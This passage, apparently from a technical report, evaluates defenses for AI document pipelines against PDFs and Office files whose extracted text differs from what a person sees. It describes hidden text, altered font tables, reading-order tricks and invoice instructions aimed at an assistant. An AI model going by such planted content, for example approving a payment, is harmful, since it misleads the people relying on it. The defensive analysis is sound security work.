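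A new parser may also reject files that the old one could open. In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried six existing parsers on about 65,000 PDFs, roughly half of them malicious. MuPDF, written in C, failed on 238. Of the Python libraries, pdfminer failed on 937 and borb on 5,971.

Malicious PDFs are often malformed because of the way they exploit a reader, so a parsing failure can be the safest result for a pipeline. Retrying the file with a more tolerant parser is less safe, because an attacker could damage a file so that the first parser rejects it and a weaker one opens it.

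### When two parsers agree

A pipeline can also run two extractors and compare their output. If one returns a total of $1,000 and the other $9,000, a person can check the page before anyone pays. This works when a mismatch between the page and the extracted text affects only some parsers, as with many of the broken fonts.

Agreement between tools proves much less. The altered ToUnicode table worked against all six text-extraction tools in Liu and Ming's study, as did several kinds of hidden text. The tools agreed because they read the same false information in the file. Li makes a similar point about rendering engines, which may share an assumption or an error even when different companies develop them.

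Two parsers can also disagree about harmless files, since they handle spacing and columns differently. Comparing only the amounts, dates and names would produce fewer false alarms than comparing all the text. Because both parsers open the file, an attacker can exploit a flaw in either one.

Comparing the extracted text with OCR of the rendered page is a better test, because the two come from different parts of the file. Liu and Ming suggest such checks as a longer-term defense. The checks would take at least as much computation as rendering every page, so they make most sense for documents that lead to payments or legal decisions.

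### Rebuilding the file

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) treats every file as hostile and builds a new one from the parts that follow the format's rules. It leaves out scripts, macros and other active content, so it doesn't have to recognize specific malware. The new file should be safer for the programs and people that open it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a related approach in its guidance on safely importing data. Tutin, writing for Glasswall, which sells CDR software, summarizes the advice as converting complex formats into simple, easily verified ones and preventing active code from running on the destination system. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* gives the example of converting an image to a bitmap, which stores the color of each pixel directly. The conversion would remove the unusual structure that a malicious image uses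 to attack a complicated decoder.

The NCSC's approach separates conversion from verification. The converter has to parse the hostile file, so an attacker might take it over. The verifier receives only the simple format, so it can be a much smaller program. It can check syntax, such as whether a table has the right number of columns, and meaning, such as whether an amount is plausible. Tutin describes a version in which software converts the data and separate hardware verifies it. An attacker who controlled the converter would still have to produce output that the hardware accepts.

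A text extractor already does the first half of this, because plain text is a simple format. An operator can do the second half with a small checker outside the parser's sandbox. The checker might enforce a maximum length, allow only expected characters, and reject any result that doesn't match a fixed structure.

Public bodies already use CDR on files from strangers. Deep Secure (2020), another company selling this kind of software, describes a British organization that followed the NCSC's guidance for documents and images that citizens upload. Deep Secure says its service makes the uploads "100% malware-free", an advertising claim, not a test result. Some official rules require less. ismcontrol.pages.dev's *ISM-0657*, a copy of one control from Australia's government security manual, requires organizations to scan manually imported data for malicious and active content but doesn't mention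 rebuilding the files.

CDR has little effect on false text if it keeps the text layer. Li notes that the Office attacks pass through CDR because they use valid files with no active content. The rebuilt budget would still store 1,000,000 and display $1,000. Dangerzone's version of CDR removes a PDF's false text layer by reducing each page to pixels, but the company then has to index the rebuilt copy, with text from OCR, instead of the original.

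### Filters that remove hidden text

OpenDataLoader, an open-source PDF extractor for AI systems, tries to remove hidden text automatically. In Liu and Ming's tests, its filters removed text of almost no size, text squashed to zero height, and text in switched-off layers. The other eight hidden-text methods still worked, including white, transparent and off-page text. The altered ToUnicode table and two of the three reading-order tricks also worked. These results don't support the claim, in a post on DEV Community, that the filters let AI agents "see only what real readers would".

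A filter can also miss small pieces of hidden text. Kimi's service usually removed hidden paragraphs but often kept a few hidden characters attached to a visible code, so it could block a false news story and still return the wrong reference number.

Stricter filters would remove more legitimate text. Wermelinger points out in *Invisible Ink* (2025) that invisible content is everywhere in PDFs because of metadata, accessibility features and the searchable text behind scanned pages. A filter that deleted all transparent text could delete every word of a scanned contract. OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet* adds that small text doesn't become invisible at any clear size, so the developer must choose a somewhat arbitrary limit.

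### A quick scan before a slow check

Liu and Ming developed a scanner for structures that could make a PDF's extracted text differ from the page, such as replacement labels, text that the renderer doesn't paint, and fonts without information about their letters. It doesn't try to interpret the page's meaning, and it takes less than 0.3 seconds per PDF on average, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering and OCR.

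The scanner flagged all 25 of the researchers' own test files, but they had written its rules with those files in mind. It flagged five of seven samples from another team's toolkit. The two it missed used metadata and zero-width characters, which it doesn't check.

The researchers also ran it on 5,000 PDFs from the web and the 4,722 academic papers to see how many ordinary files it would flag.

| What the scanner found | Web PDFs | Academic papers |
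|---|---|---|
| Possible text overrides | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Possible hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Ambiguous reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Incomplete font information | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The high rate of font warnings in academic papers comes mainly from LaTeX, which often embeds fonts without a table linking shapes to letters. The researchers examined 30 of these warnings and found all were harmless. A university that blocked every flagged file would therefore reject many ordinary papers.

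The scanner is more useful for choosing which files to render. It would flag at most about 10% of the academic papers, which is the total if no paper triggered more than one kind of warning. For 100,000 such papers, the scan would take about 8 hours and rendering the flagged ones about 56 hours, compared with more than 550 hours to render them all. This approach depends on the scanner detecting the trick, so a file that uses a new one could get through without being rendered.

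### Prism applies Office's display rules

Li's proposed defense for Office files, Prism, avoids rendering when it can. The Office specification determines most of what a person sees, including which text is hidden and how a number format changes a value. Prism applies these rules directly to the file:

1. It collects the text, cell values and positioned objects.
2. It removes anything that Office hides in its default view.
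3. It applies number formats to the stored values.
4. It puts the text in order and passes it to the model.

For the budget spreadsheet, this produces 1,000 instead of 1,000,000. Prism also checks the background before deciding that text is invisible, so it keeps white text on a colored background, which a simple filter might delete.

The specification doesn't settle cases where the meaning depends on the layout. For these, Prism renders the file in LibreOffice and Quick Look and has a vision-language model read both images. If the two versions differ, Prism reports the text as ambiguous.

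Prism corrected all five of Li's original attacks. It also recovered the visible text from the 28 extra attack files, and three language models answered correctly whenever they received its output. In a separate test of 26 slide layouts, it found the correct order for all 14 that had only one reasonable order. The results are promising, but Li designed both the attacks and the defense. Text half a point high got past the part of Prism that reads the file directly, and Li has not tested whether the rendering step would catch it. The current version also doesn't cover chart text in Excel or most of the places where PowerPoint can store hidden text.

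Prism can either replace an application's extractor or check its output. As a checker, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%). Some of these did contain text that a person wouldn't see, such as text outside a slide's visible area. To avoid flagging ordinary slides, the checker ignores changes in the order of whole lines. It can therefore miss the attack that swaps the contractor and the client, so slides need the version that replaces the extractor.

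Prism takes about 0.5 milliseconds per file without rendering, but about 12 seconds when it has to render. Li estimates the share of files that need rendering from how many contain text boxes or similar objects. The table applies these shares to 100,000 files of each type.

| File type | Share that needs rendering | Processing time for 100,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| Excel | 4% | 13 hours |
| Word | 21% | 70 hours |
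| PowerPoint | 99% | 330 hours |

For Word, 21,000 files at 12 seconds each take 70 hours. Reading the other 79,000 takes less than a minute. Ten machines could finish the job in 7 hours, which is manageable for a company indexing its archive once. But a user of a chat assistant would have to wait 12 seconds for almost every presentation.

An attacker can also force Prism to render a file by adding a text box. The file then reaches LibreOffice, which has had its own flaws, so the rendering step needs a sandbox.

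### Classifying malicious PDFs

Scanners for false text don't look for exploits. In 2025, Liu and colleagues, two of whom later wrote the split-view research, developed a classifier that does. It translates each object in a PDF into a simple code-like description, uses a language model to represent what the object does, and analyzes how the objects refer to each other. A script that runs automatically when someone opens the file would look different from an ordinary form calculation, even if both use JavaScript.

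A version of the classifier that can run on a company's own machines flagged only 0.07% of harmless files in an older collection of PDFs. In a newer and more varied collection, it caught 98.1% of malicious files but also flagged about 4.8% of harmless ones. The 4.8% rate is a better guide for a company, because its documents will also differ from the training data. If one in 1,000 incoming PDFs were malicious, the classifier would raise almost 50 false alarms for each malicious file it caught.

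The classifier caught every example in which the researchers had hidden malicious code inside a harmless PDF. They attribute this to how it represents each object and the links between objects. They also wrote a parser that can repair malformed files, because a classifier can't label a file that its parser fails to open.

These results are for malicious PDFs in general, which mostly target the applications people use to open PDFs. They don't show how well the classifier would recognize an attack on a Python extractor or an XXE attack in a form.

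### Which measure works against which attack

The table separates files that exploit a program from files whose extracted text differs from the visible page.

| Measure | Effect on exploits | Effect on false or hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only page images | Replaces the extractor's flaws with the renderer's | Stops most PDF tricks if the pipeline renders every page |
| Parser with fewer features | Removes flaws in the missing features | Stops tricks that rely on those features |
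| Memory-safe parser | Stops most memory corruption | None |
| Switching from a flawed parser | Stops attacks on that flaw | Changes which tricks work |
| Comparing two extractors | Gives attackers a second target | Catches tricks that affect only one |
| CDR that keeps the text | Protects programs that open the new file | Little |
| CDR that reduces pages to pixels | Protects programs that open the new file | Removes a PDF's false text layer |
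| OpenDataLoader's filters | None | Remove some hidden text |
| Liu and Ming's scanner | None | Flags known PDF tricks |
| Prism | None | Corrects most known Office tricks |
| Malware classifier | Flags many malicious PDFs | None |

Nearly every measure that reduces false text requires another program to open the untrusted file, so that program should run in a sandbox with the extractor. A company that processes invoices could scan every PDF, render any that the scanner flags, and compare the extracted total with the rendered page before paying any invoice. For Office files, it could use an extractor that applies display rules, as Prism does.

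None of these measures can show whether visible text is true or safe to follow. If an invoice contains a visible instruction for the assistant to approve a payment, a perfect rendering will reproduce it accurately. The application then has to limit what the model can do, for example by requiring a person to approve each payment.
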